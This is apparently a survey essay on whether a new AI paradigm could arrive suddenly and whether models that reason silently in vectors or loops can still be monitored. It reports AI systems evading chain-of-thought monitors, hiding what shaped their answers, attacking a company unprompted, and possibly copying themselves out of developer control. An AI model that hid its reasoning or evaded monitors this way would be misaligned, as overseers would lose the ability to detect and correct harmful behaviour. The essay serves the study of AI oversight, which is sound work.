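**Existing chips may be poorly suited to a new architecture.** AI chips reach their advertised speed when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A reader of Byrnes's 2023 essay objected that the brain's signals are sparse (few connections are active at any moment) and that graphics cards handle such work much less efficiently. If a new design ran chips at 1% of their advertised speed, compared with 40% for a transformer, a thousandfold efficiency gain would shrink to 25-fold. However, people searching for new methods test them on the chips they have, so they are more likely to notice and pursue methods that run well on those chips.

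**Memory.** Byrnes estimates that everything a brain has learned comes to at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on one RTX 4090. An engineer who works on AI chips allowed one byte per synapse and got 68 terabytes, over 5,000 times as much. Holding that would take about 960 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and cost perhaps $50 million, including the rest of the equipment. The engineer said AI companies can easily afford this, so it wouldn't prevent the first system, but it would greatly limit the number of copies. The 200,000 chips are fast enough to run 800,000 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, but if every copy needs its own 68 terabytes, they have enough memory for only about 200.

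Copies of an LLM avoid this problem because they can share one set of weights. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, their weights would differ and they would no longer avoid it.

**Data.** A new architecture that learns from text could use the large, carefully prepared datasets that companies have built for LLMs. One that learns by acting would need an environment to act in. Computer simulations can run faster than real life and in thousands of versions at once, so this need might barely slow down a system that learned mathematics or programming. A system that had to learn from chemistry experiments or from dealing with people would have to wait for reactions to finish or people to respond.

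**Experiments.** A new method rarely works at its best the first time. In 2020, influential guidance from OpenAI led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind researchers corrected the guidance in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction improves efficiency nearly tenfold at what they call the 2025 frontier scale. They say that working out how best to scale transformers took many years, and that other architectures might need a similar effort.

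But another of their results suggests that a first version can be quite good. When they removed four later improvements from the transformer, returning it to roughly its 2017 form, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute. At the small scale of these tests, the original transformer already had most of the advantage over the LSTM.

Byrnes expects very little of this work to remain once a new method begins to look impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He reasons that a system that learns without imitating people has to reach human understanding on its own, and that whatever lets it do so should also take it further. He cites AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human player was hard, but that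 going well beyond it took very little extra work.

In a board game, though, the program can play millions of games in a short time, and the winner of each is clear at once. An AGI trying to invent a drug or run a company would often have to wait to find out whether it had succeeded, however many chips it had.

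## Does the history of technology make a sudden jump likely?

Even if existing computers could run a much better kind of AI, it might still arrive gradually, since large jumps in technology are rare. But some of those jumps closely resemble what would happen if LLMs stalled and a new design took over.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a set of 21 case studies that mostly track the best performance anyone had achieved by each date. The investigators measured a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement:

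jump in years = (new record − record expected from the trend) / yearly improvement

If ships had been getting two metres longer each year and a new one was 60 metres longer than the trend predicted, that would be a 30-year jump.

One investigation of past technological trends found ten jumps that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a 1987 material that worked as a superconductor at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The investigation mostly covered trends where someone already suspected a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per kilogram of explosive, but much less clearly one in energy per dollar.

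Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also awkward for AI, where even a thousandfold gain in efficiency equals only about two to nine years of progress on most estimates. So the rarity of jumps equal to a century of progress isn't much comfort.

Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but neither had thousands of well-funded researchers looking for it. Nuclear chain reactions are a better example. They depended on advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may similarly depend on a missing piece of theory. Money and effort don't guarantee that people find an idea quickly, even if it turns out to be simple. Byrnes points out that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,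 a famous problem in mathematics.

### Pauses followed by rapid growth

If LLMs stalled while chips kept improving, a new method might quickly bring AI back to its earlier trend. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for this pattern of a pause followed by rapid catching up.

The best match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and it rose little from then until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, record-breakers put them in cars, and the record rose extremely fast for two years but still fell slightly short of its old trend. The cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars, and if the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

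The search was meant to inform a debate about whether governments should pause AI development, so it counted only pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban. It excluded cases in which a technology had reached its own limits, which are the ones that matter if LLMs stall.

Optical cables and particle accelerators are two cases where new designs brought rapid gains. Optical cables improved through a series of designs, each of which made rapid gains and then levelled off. Most new designs needed one major change, but the fourth generation needed three at once, so it came late. Performance then rose quickly enough to rejoin the earlier trend. Particle accelerators also improved slowly as an old design neared its limits, then quickly after a new one arrived.

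Alexander expects AI progress to resume at its old rate after a stall, but these examples suggest it could briefly go faster. If LLMs stalled for five years and their successor caught up with the old trend, as optical cables did, five years of delayed progress would arrive in a short burst. But two examples picked from hundreds of graphs aren't enough to estimate how likely that is, especially since new accelerator designs took several rounds of improvement to deliver their full benefit.

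The Washington Naval Treaty limited fleets after the First World War. One reader argued that the United States then built up its navy at extraordinary speed because aircraft had kept improving in the meantime. By his count, which treated a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, American carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. A naval historian objected that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, even without the treaty. The figures for total tonnage were also unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even on those figures, none of the other great powers except perhaps Italy showed the same pattern. It is therefore unclear how much of the American buildup was due to the pause under the treaty and how much to the war.

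AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a great historical comparison exists. Such a comparison would need something that played the role of training compute and grew until an outside event interrupted its growth.

### Old computers with new chess software

Chess offers a direct test of whether old hardware could have done more with better software. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the forum writer hippke, estimates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would reach the same playing strength on a 486 personal computer from 1994.

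Before Deep Blue won, people already had desktop computers powerful enough for world-champion chess and lacked only the software. That is a clear example of an overhang, but it didn't produce a sudden jump. Programmers improved chess software over many years, while computers kept getting faster. This supports Byrnes's belief that today's chips could do far more than they do now, but not his belief that people will find the necessary software all at once.

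The chess programs that use neural networks also lost more strength on slow machines than the traditional ones did. A new method may therefore need modern hardware before it is better than the old one. The transformer is a similar case, since its advantage over LSTMs grew with scale.

### What happened after the transformer

More than five years passed between the transformer paper in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A successor to the transformer could develop faster if most of that time was spent building bigger computers, which now exist, but it would take about as long if most of the time was spent learning how to use the design.

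AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. Nobody knows, but AI Impacts expects experience to make some difference, since a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier.

A small model called nanochat gives a rough idea of what experience is worth. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how that saving might break down:

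6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

This guess fits the total, but Byrnes didn't check it in detail. If it is about right, everything except the cheaper hardware together accounted for a factor of 100. A company with a big enough data centre could have made up for that lack of experience by using more computing power, but a university group could not. A new method might therefore improve abruptly at a rich company and slowly at a small laboratory.

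Most new architectures have brought no jump. According to one of Byrnes's commenters, Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM (a modernised LSTM) had roughly matched the transformer by 2025 but had not clearly surpassed it. Developers have also begun to mix designs. For example, IBM's Granite 4.0 family of 2025 includes models that combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. If AI changes gradually in this way, there may be no sharp break.

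But these designs all learn to predict text, as transformers do. Their record suggests that changing the architecture alone will probably not cause a jump. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of changing what a system learns from or what it is trained to do.

### Whether a weak version would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI will take off gradually. Before people can build a very powerful version of a technology, they can usually build a worse one. If that one is useful, it makes money and attracts investment, and competitors will already have taken the easy gains by the time the powerful version arrives. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, while there was still some time to react.

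Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applies this reasoning to a new paradigm in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions to be inefficient and need huge amounts of compute. Researchers might also combine them with LLMs, which would make the change smoother. He thinks that before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and that the gap would be more than a year.

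Byrnes replies that a worse version of brain-like AGI would be almost useless. An LLM picks up human knowledge by imitating text, so even a weak one can write a passable letter. Brain-like AGI wouldn't have that head start. It would also have to compete with LLMs, and would struggle to attract attention or money until it could do things they can't.

Byrnes thinks nearly all the difficult work would be done by then, so he estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes LLMs will lead to superintelligence, estimated that crossing a similar gap would take millions of person-years of research. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. He thinks the developers would realistically gain months rather than years by deliberately slowing down.

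His two years begin only once the method does something impressive. Before that, there could be years of less impressive work that specialists could follow. He thinks the field just before the breakthrough will probably resemble probabilistic programming, a way of writing software that reasons about uncertainty. Probabilistic programming has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people ignore it.

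The claim about money looks doubtful, since LeCun's company raised a billion dollars with no product expected soon. Investors will evidently fund a new paradigm before it can compete with LLMs, so a large company could be running an inefficient early version well before the efficient one exists. That would make the early version harder to overlook, even if it wasn't useful.

### What could slow the last stretch

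Byrnes thinks that once AGI reached human level, it could surpass people in many ways, because its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they had learned. A defender of gradual takeoff could reply that developers would use these advantages earlier, to compensate for the system's remaining weaknesses, so it would pass through the range of human ability slowly.

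Byrnes responds that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the system do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of an obstacle that would do both.

Greenblatt answers that compute efficiency would be an obstacle. The first impressive system might be better than people at some tasks but need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Matching the brain's efficiency would take a good deal of research, and until then progress would also depend on how fast companies could obtain more chips. This is the kind of obstacle Byrnes asked for, but it exists only if the first version needs a lot of compute. If Byrnes is right that it would run on a few chips, there would be plenty of spare hardware.

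Another commenter suggested that the brain may rely on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself, so AI researchers who had found only some of the 20 should already have a useful system. That system might be very expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could then take a long time.

Byrnes accepts that the system would work badly before it worked well, but he thinks a version missing important parts wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't already do. Another commenter's comparison supports his view. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but a copy of a modern engine, built piece by piece, might not run until the last piece was in place. The comparison fits a project to copy the brain, which is what Byrnes expects. It fits less well if researchers reach AGI by inventing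 and testing their own methods, since they would tend to keep whatever improved their results.

Greenblatt also thinks developers could get useful results sooner by adding far more imitation of human data than the brain uses. Byrnes disagrees. He imagines a woman with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation. He thinks it would hinder her learning, because she would repeat remarks that she ought to question. Greenblatt answers that developers only need to find some way to use such data, even if the brain's own algorithm couldn't use it.

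#### Lessons from Go

Both sides cite programs that play Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. By hour 40 it had used a little under three times as much compute as it had by hour 15, which seems to support Byrnes.

Greenblatt thinks this understates the difficulty, partly because the final version used a larger network and more compute. He measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely human players vary. A strong player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. He estimates that going from the first level to the second would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

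For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 40,000 times as much compute

Whether this slows a team down depends on how much compute it already uses. A team that reached a strong human level on ten chips could increase its compute 300-fold by moving to 3,000 chips, which is easy for a large company. A 40,000-fold increase would require 400,000 chips, or fewer chips and a longer training run. A team that had already filled the largest data centre would have to build more capacity or make its method more efficient, and either would take time.

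Byrnes likens LLMs to the older Go programs and his new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, but his argument leaves out that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, as Greenblatt points out. If the comparison holds, LLMs would automate a good share of human work first, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two with vast amounts of compute. That would still be fast, but the world would be much better prepared than in Byrnes's main scenario.

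### What Byrnes concludes from the history of LLMs

Greenblatt assumes that a new method would need a long series of improvements. Byrnes later examined whether LLMs had needed one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes two views. One is that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that they need thousands of person-years to find improvements that together make a method many times more efficient.

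He finds that the history of LLMs mostly supports the first school. Apart from the transformer and the correction to OpenAI's guidance on model size, he estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that removing several later improvements barely affected the transformer's efficiency. If a new paradigm behaved the same way, its first good version would already be close to its best.

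But the estimate leaves out some important advances. Byrnes couldn't put a number on the methods that let LLMs handle long texts. He treats training on human feedback and long chains of thought as changes that can't properly be measured as efficiency gains, but they are a large part of why people find LLMs useful. The transformer's learning algorithm may have been nearly finished by 2018, but turning it into ChatGPT took several more years.

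Byrnes expects his new paradigm to need neither huge human datasets nor much compute, so researchers could run many more experiments and improve it faster than they improved LLMs. His case for a sudden jump is consistent, but it depends more on his theory of the brain than on the history of AI. He admits that he isn't an expert on LLM training and that comparisons like this are weak evidence.

### How far the past can settle the question

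Past cases count against very high confidence in a sudden jump. Greenblatt points out that people who expected gradual progress predicted the enormous investment in AI before AGI, while people who expected a sudden jump didn't. He treats this as about two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. By that ratio, someone who was 90% sure of a sudden jump (odds of 9 to 1) should become about 82% sure (4.5 to 1).

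History is a poorer guide to how large a jump could be. Many past improvements gave bigger gains at larger scale, and Forethought treats this as weak evidence that estimates based on past progress won't hold in future. We would also need to know whether an incomplete version of the new AI would be useful. That depends on its design, and we can't learn it from the history of ships or optical cables.

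Greenblatt expects gradual progress but still takes a jump seriously. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. But he gives about a 10% chance that a breakthrough brings at least two years of progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that this happens before superintelligence. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of such a breakthrough.

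## Can AI systems still be monitored if they stop reasoning in words?

Developers of a new kind of AI would need some way to catch it misbehaving. With today's leading LLMs, they can often do this by reading the chain of thought. AI companies run automated monitors, usually other LLMs, that flag anything suspicious in this text so that a person or program can step in. The text also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (2026) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

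### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

While a transformer computes a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each position can use what earlier positions computed, but only up to the layer below. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model turns it into a token, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

Suppose a model has 100 layers. Without writing a token, it can carry out a chain of steps that each depend on the one before for at most 100 layers, however long the question is. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layers long, but it has to pass through a written token at least every 100 layers.

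Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on any hard enough task, and that people can normally understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training. A model that has learned from human text tends to use words the way people do, though it could in principle give them meanings that nobody else could decode.

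Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the argument. Some reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. The argument also applies only to harmful acts that need long reasoning. The researchers think sabotage is likely to need it, as is an AI copying itself out of its developer's control, but an AI that people trust with important decisions could do damage with very little thought. Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. A monitor can catch misbehaviour there too, but finding nothing is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

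### Replacing words with vectors

At the end of each step, an LLM has a vector that represents what it has worked out so far. It converts the vector into a probability for every token, picks one token and feeds it back in. This discards most of the information in the vector, since one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that conversion. Their method, called Coconut, works as follows:

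1. The model reads the question and then a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. It feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

The model first learns from solutions written in words. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, starting with the first. Only the remaining text counts towards the training score, so the model isn't trained to make the vectors mean the same as the words they replaced.

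Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, the model got 34.1% right with latent reasoning, 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with none. Latent reasoning used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles where planning ahead helps, the model scored 97.0% with latent reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning.

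Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the vectors, which can each hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the branch the model rated most likely after the first vector had a probability of 33%. After the second vector, it assigned 87% to a step on a different branch. But their control tests weaken this explanation. A model that went through the same staged training without vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the gain there probably came from the training schedule. The vectors did help on the maths problems, where the model without them scored only 21.6%.

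Later latent methods have narrowed the gap with written reasoning on maths. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared versions of a model with about a billion weights. Two latent methods scored around 56% on GSM8k, against 62% for written reasoning.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also do more work before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a transformer with two layers that process the input, four that can run repeatedly and two that produce the next token. If e is the processed input, R the four-layer block and s the model's internal state, which starts as random numbers, then loop i computes

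sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

With 32 loops, the model's eight layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

With worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 42% on GSM8k with 32 loops and 0% with one loop. Geiping and colleagues also used the same data to train a version without loops. After 180 billion tokens, early in training, the looped model scored 10% and the version without loops scored 2%.

Whether looping saves money is less clear. The model has only 3.5 billion weights, which saves memory, but training it took nearly as much compute as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion. That is about 1.5×10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. OLMo 2, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights, took about 1.7×10²³ FLOP and scored 66% on the same test, though it had better training data. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that each loop also makes the user wait longer,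 and that the memory for stored keys and values normally grows with the number of loops. However, Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

### How much a system can do without writing

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes comparing such designs by how many steps in a row a system can take without passing through readable text. Developers can work this out before training, from the design, the training recipe and the planned settings. Here is a rough version for a 100-layer network, counting only layers.

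| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 100 layers |
| Transformer that runs all its layers four times | 400 layers |
| Coconut with 100 vectors | 10,100 layers |
| Text diffusion that keeps every draft in words | 100 layers |
| LSTM | No fixed limit, grows with the length of the text |

By this measure, looping a fixed number of times is no worse than adding layers. An ordinary transformer with 400 layers could do as much computation silently as the looped one in the table. Coconut, by contrast, has no fixed limit, because its chain gets longer with every vector. LSTMs never had a limit either, because they pass their state from each position to the next without turning it into words.

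Where text diffusion models belong in the table depends on what they carry from one pass over the text to the next. If they carry only words, an overseer can save every draft. The drafts might still be harder to follow than a chain of thought, because the answer can appear before the reasons for it and the model may later overwrite a revealing line. A monitor that saw only the finished text would miss that line. But some diffusion models refine numbers and turn them into words only at the end, which is much closer to latent reasoning. Geiping and colleagues noticed how much their loops resembled diffusion and tried adding the random noise it uses, but this didn't help.

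### Whether a leading model already reasons this way

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses looping in part of its network. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers objected to the alarm this caused and said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on an internet forum.

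If that is right, Astra can do no more reasoning without writing it out than an ordinary transformer with up to twice GPT-4's depth. Its design would differ modestly from the usual one, and far less than Coconut's does.

Another forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, questions whether the limit holds. To save memory, a looped model can let each position read what earlier positions stored during their later loops, and Geiping and colleagues showed that their model can work this way. A late result from one position can then enter the next position's early loops without becoming a word, so the chain of unwritten reasoning can grow with the length of the text. The post's author tested several models on chains of simple arithmetic, which they had to solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra solved chains about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol,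 the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The author acknowledges that this result proves nothing by itself, and better training could also explain it.

### How readable reasoning is weakening anyway

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model answered a question about what Astra had done in a task, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning.

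The main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappears when the reasoning is long, but a gap remained on two sets of tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier LLMs, too, often relied on a leaked answer or a user's stated belief without mentioning it. So the chain of thought was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer.

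Astra is also much better at controlling the form of its reasoning. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so to avoid detection. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, though monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did much better.

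OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from architecture, since Astra can do more without words than its predecessors but still seems to need them on hard enough tasks.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is encouraging, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the reasoning revealed less.

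### Whether looping is to blame

According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder even without a change in architecture, because better models make fewer mistakes that they have to correct in writing and can do more of a task without writing out the steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether architecture also makes monitoring harder, using Ouro, a family of small models from ByteDance. Ouro normally runs its layers four times but can run them more than that.

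In five of their eight sets of questions, Wang and colleagues slipped in the correct answer as the user's guess. In some tests, they also told the model not to reveal what its answer was based on. A second LLM then judged whether the reasoning admitted to relying on the guess. To score the results, they first worked out how many of the model's correct answers must have depended on it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without. At least

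(0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75%

of its correct answers then depended on the guess. If the second LLM flags 60% of them, the score is 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%.

For the smaller Ouro model under instructions to conceal, doubling the loops from four to eight had these effects:

| Type of question | Score with four loops | Score with eight loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
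| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores on the other five types of question stayed fairly stable. Ouro's accuracy mostly didn't drop with more loops, so the falls don't seem to come from the model simply working badly. But when Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor.

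Extra silent computation can make a model's reasoning less revealing, at least when the model has been told to hide something, but looping isn't uniquely bad. The evidence is thin because the loop-by-loop comparison covers only one family of models, with at most 2.6 billion weights, run at up to twice their usual depth. We can't tell from it how much of Astra's decline is due to its architecture.

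### Monitoring a system that doesn't use words

If a system reasons in vectors, researchers can try to translate the vectors into words. When Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut's first vector on a maths problem, they often got an intermediate result of the calculation. SIM-CoT, one of the latent methods that Ferreira and colleagues studied, trains a separate decoder to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

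Ferreira and colleagues tested how much monitoring such methods can preserve. They trained models to rely on hints, then tried to detect from a single answer whether the hint had changed it. The most reliable monitor across tasks was a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers. The probe worked about equally well whether the model had reasoned in words or in vectors. A monitor trained on translated vectors did as well as the probe on maths, but worse on common-sense questions, where many different lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

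This is good evidence that latent reasoning doesn't have to end monitoring. But the researchers trained the probe on examples where they knew whether the hint had mattered, because they could remove it and ask again. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of an advanced AI secretly planning sabotage. A probe detects only what it has been trained to detect, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a plan that the monitor's designers never thought to look for.

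Looped networks may be easier to study in one respect, because the same few layers do most of the computation. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, so the final layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. This lets researchers see how an answer develops. They also saw the state move in regular orbits on numerical problems. When they asked an unsafe question, the state settled most slowly at the key words. These patterns show where the model needs more computation, but they don't reveal what it intends to do.

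### What developers have promised

OpenAI calls preserving readable reasoning a core research goal. It says it won't let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to explain its approach in the coming months.

Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper recommends that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture, and that they record the decision publicly if they release the model. But the authors wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

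Even a firm promise from OpenAI wouldn't bind other companies. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard with precise technical requirements. One requirement could be a cap on silent depth, which an auditor could check from the design. But a cap wouldn't stop a model from leaving things out of its written reasoning, so the finished model would still need to be tested.

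### A new paradigm or just a more efficient one

Written reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting, so developers have a reason to get the same answer from fewer words whatever architecture they use. Companies may also want to hide the reasoning from competitors, who can train their own models on it. The gradual loss of readable reasoning would therefore probably continue even if LLMs remained dominant.

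Worse, a new paradigm could remove the limit on silent reasoning altogether. As long as that limit exists, a long enough task will force a model to put some of its reasoning into text. A model using a method like Coconut, extended to thousands of vectors, could finish the task without doing so. Translating the silent reasoning into words might also fail. Coconut and SIM-CoT both learned from reasoning that was already in words, and SIM-CoT's decoder needs those written steps to train on. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would learn mostly from its own experience, so there might be no written version of its thoughts to train a decoder on.

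So far, in models far smaller than the leading ones, latent reasoning has mostly matched written reasoning on simple tasks and fallen short on maths. Developers who want readable reasoning can still have it with little loss of performance. DeepSeek, for example, accepted slightly worse performance to keep its model's reasoning in one language. If a latent system became much better than any system that reasons in words, developers who kept readable reasoning would give up that advantage.

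*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines how developers could argue that a model is safe because people can read its reasoning. They would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. For an LLM, they can test this by turning off the written reasoning and seeing which dangerous tasks it can still do. A fully latent system never writes its reasoning down, so developers would have to show either that it can't do those tasks or that a second model can reliably translate its reasoning into words.

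## Do tools for reading a model's internals work on other architectures?

Developers can examine the numbers inside a system even when it never writes its reasoning down. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how they produce a network's behaviour. Researchers developed most of its current tools on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that many of these tools don't apply directly to other designs. How well a tool works on another design depends mostly on what the tool needs the network to contain.

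### What each tool needs

Attention analysis is the tool most tied to a particular design, because it works only on networks that have attention. In a transformer, the attention weights show how much each position draws on every earlier one. Researchers can read these weights, or cut the connection between two chosen words and see whether the model's answer changes.

Other tools use the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. Each layer ℓ reads the sum so far, h, computes an update F and adds it:

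h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

An LLM converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion partway through, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens does the same after applying a correction that researchers train separately for each layer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers can also isolate one layer's update and measure how far it pushed the model towards a particular token. All these methods require a running sum and an output that people can read.

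A third group of tools requires only that a model have internal activity researchers can measure. One is the probe, a small classifier like the one Ferreira and colleagues trained to detect the influence of hints. Another is steering, in which researchers average a model's activity over examples of some behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the opposite, and add the difference back in while the model runs. If the behaviour becomes more common, they have evidence that this direction in the activity helps to cause it.

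A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose the behaviour in advance. It is a small extra network that rewrites each vector of activity, x, as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. If the strengths of the features are f₁, f₂ and so on, and x̂ is the vector rebuilt from them, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another LLM then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

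### Recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV were the first big test of whether these tools work on other architectures, in 2024. Both have a residual stream but no attention, so tools built to study attention were the most likely to fail.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared RNNs with transformers of similar size. The tuned lens worked without modification, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in a transformer. Steering also worked, though somewhat less strongly. The researchers tested it on seven behaviours, including made-up facts, flattery and a survival instinct. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, steering changed the likelihood of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. Flattery and refusal hardly changed in either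 model.

They could also steer the running state, which a transformer doesn't have. When they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a vector to its state just before it answered, it wrote the story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone.

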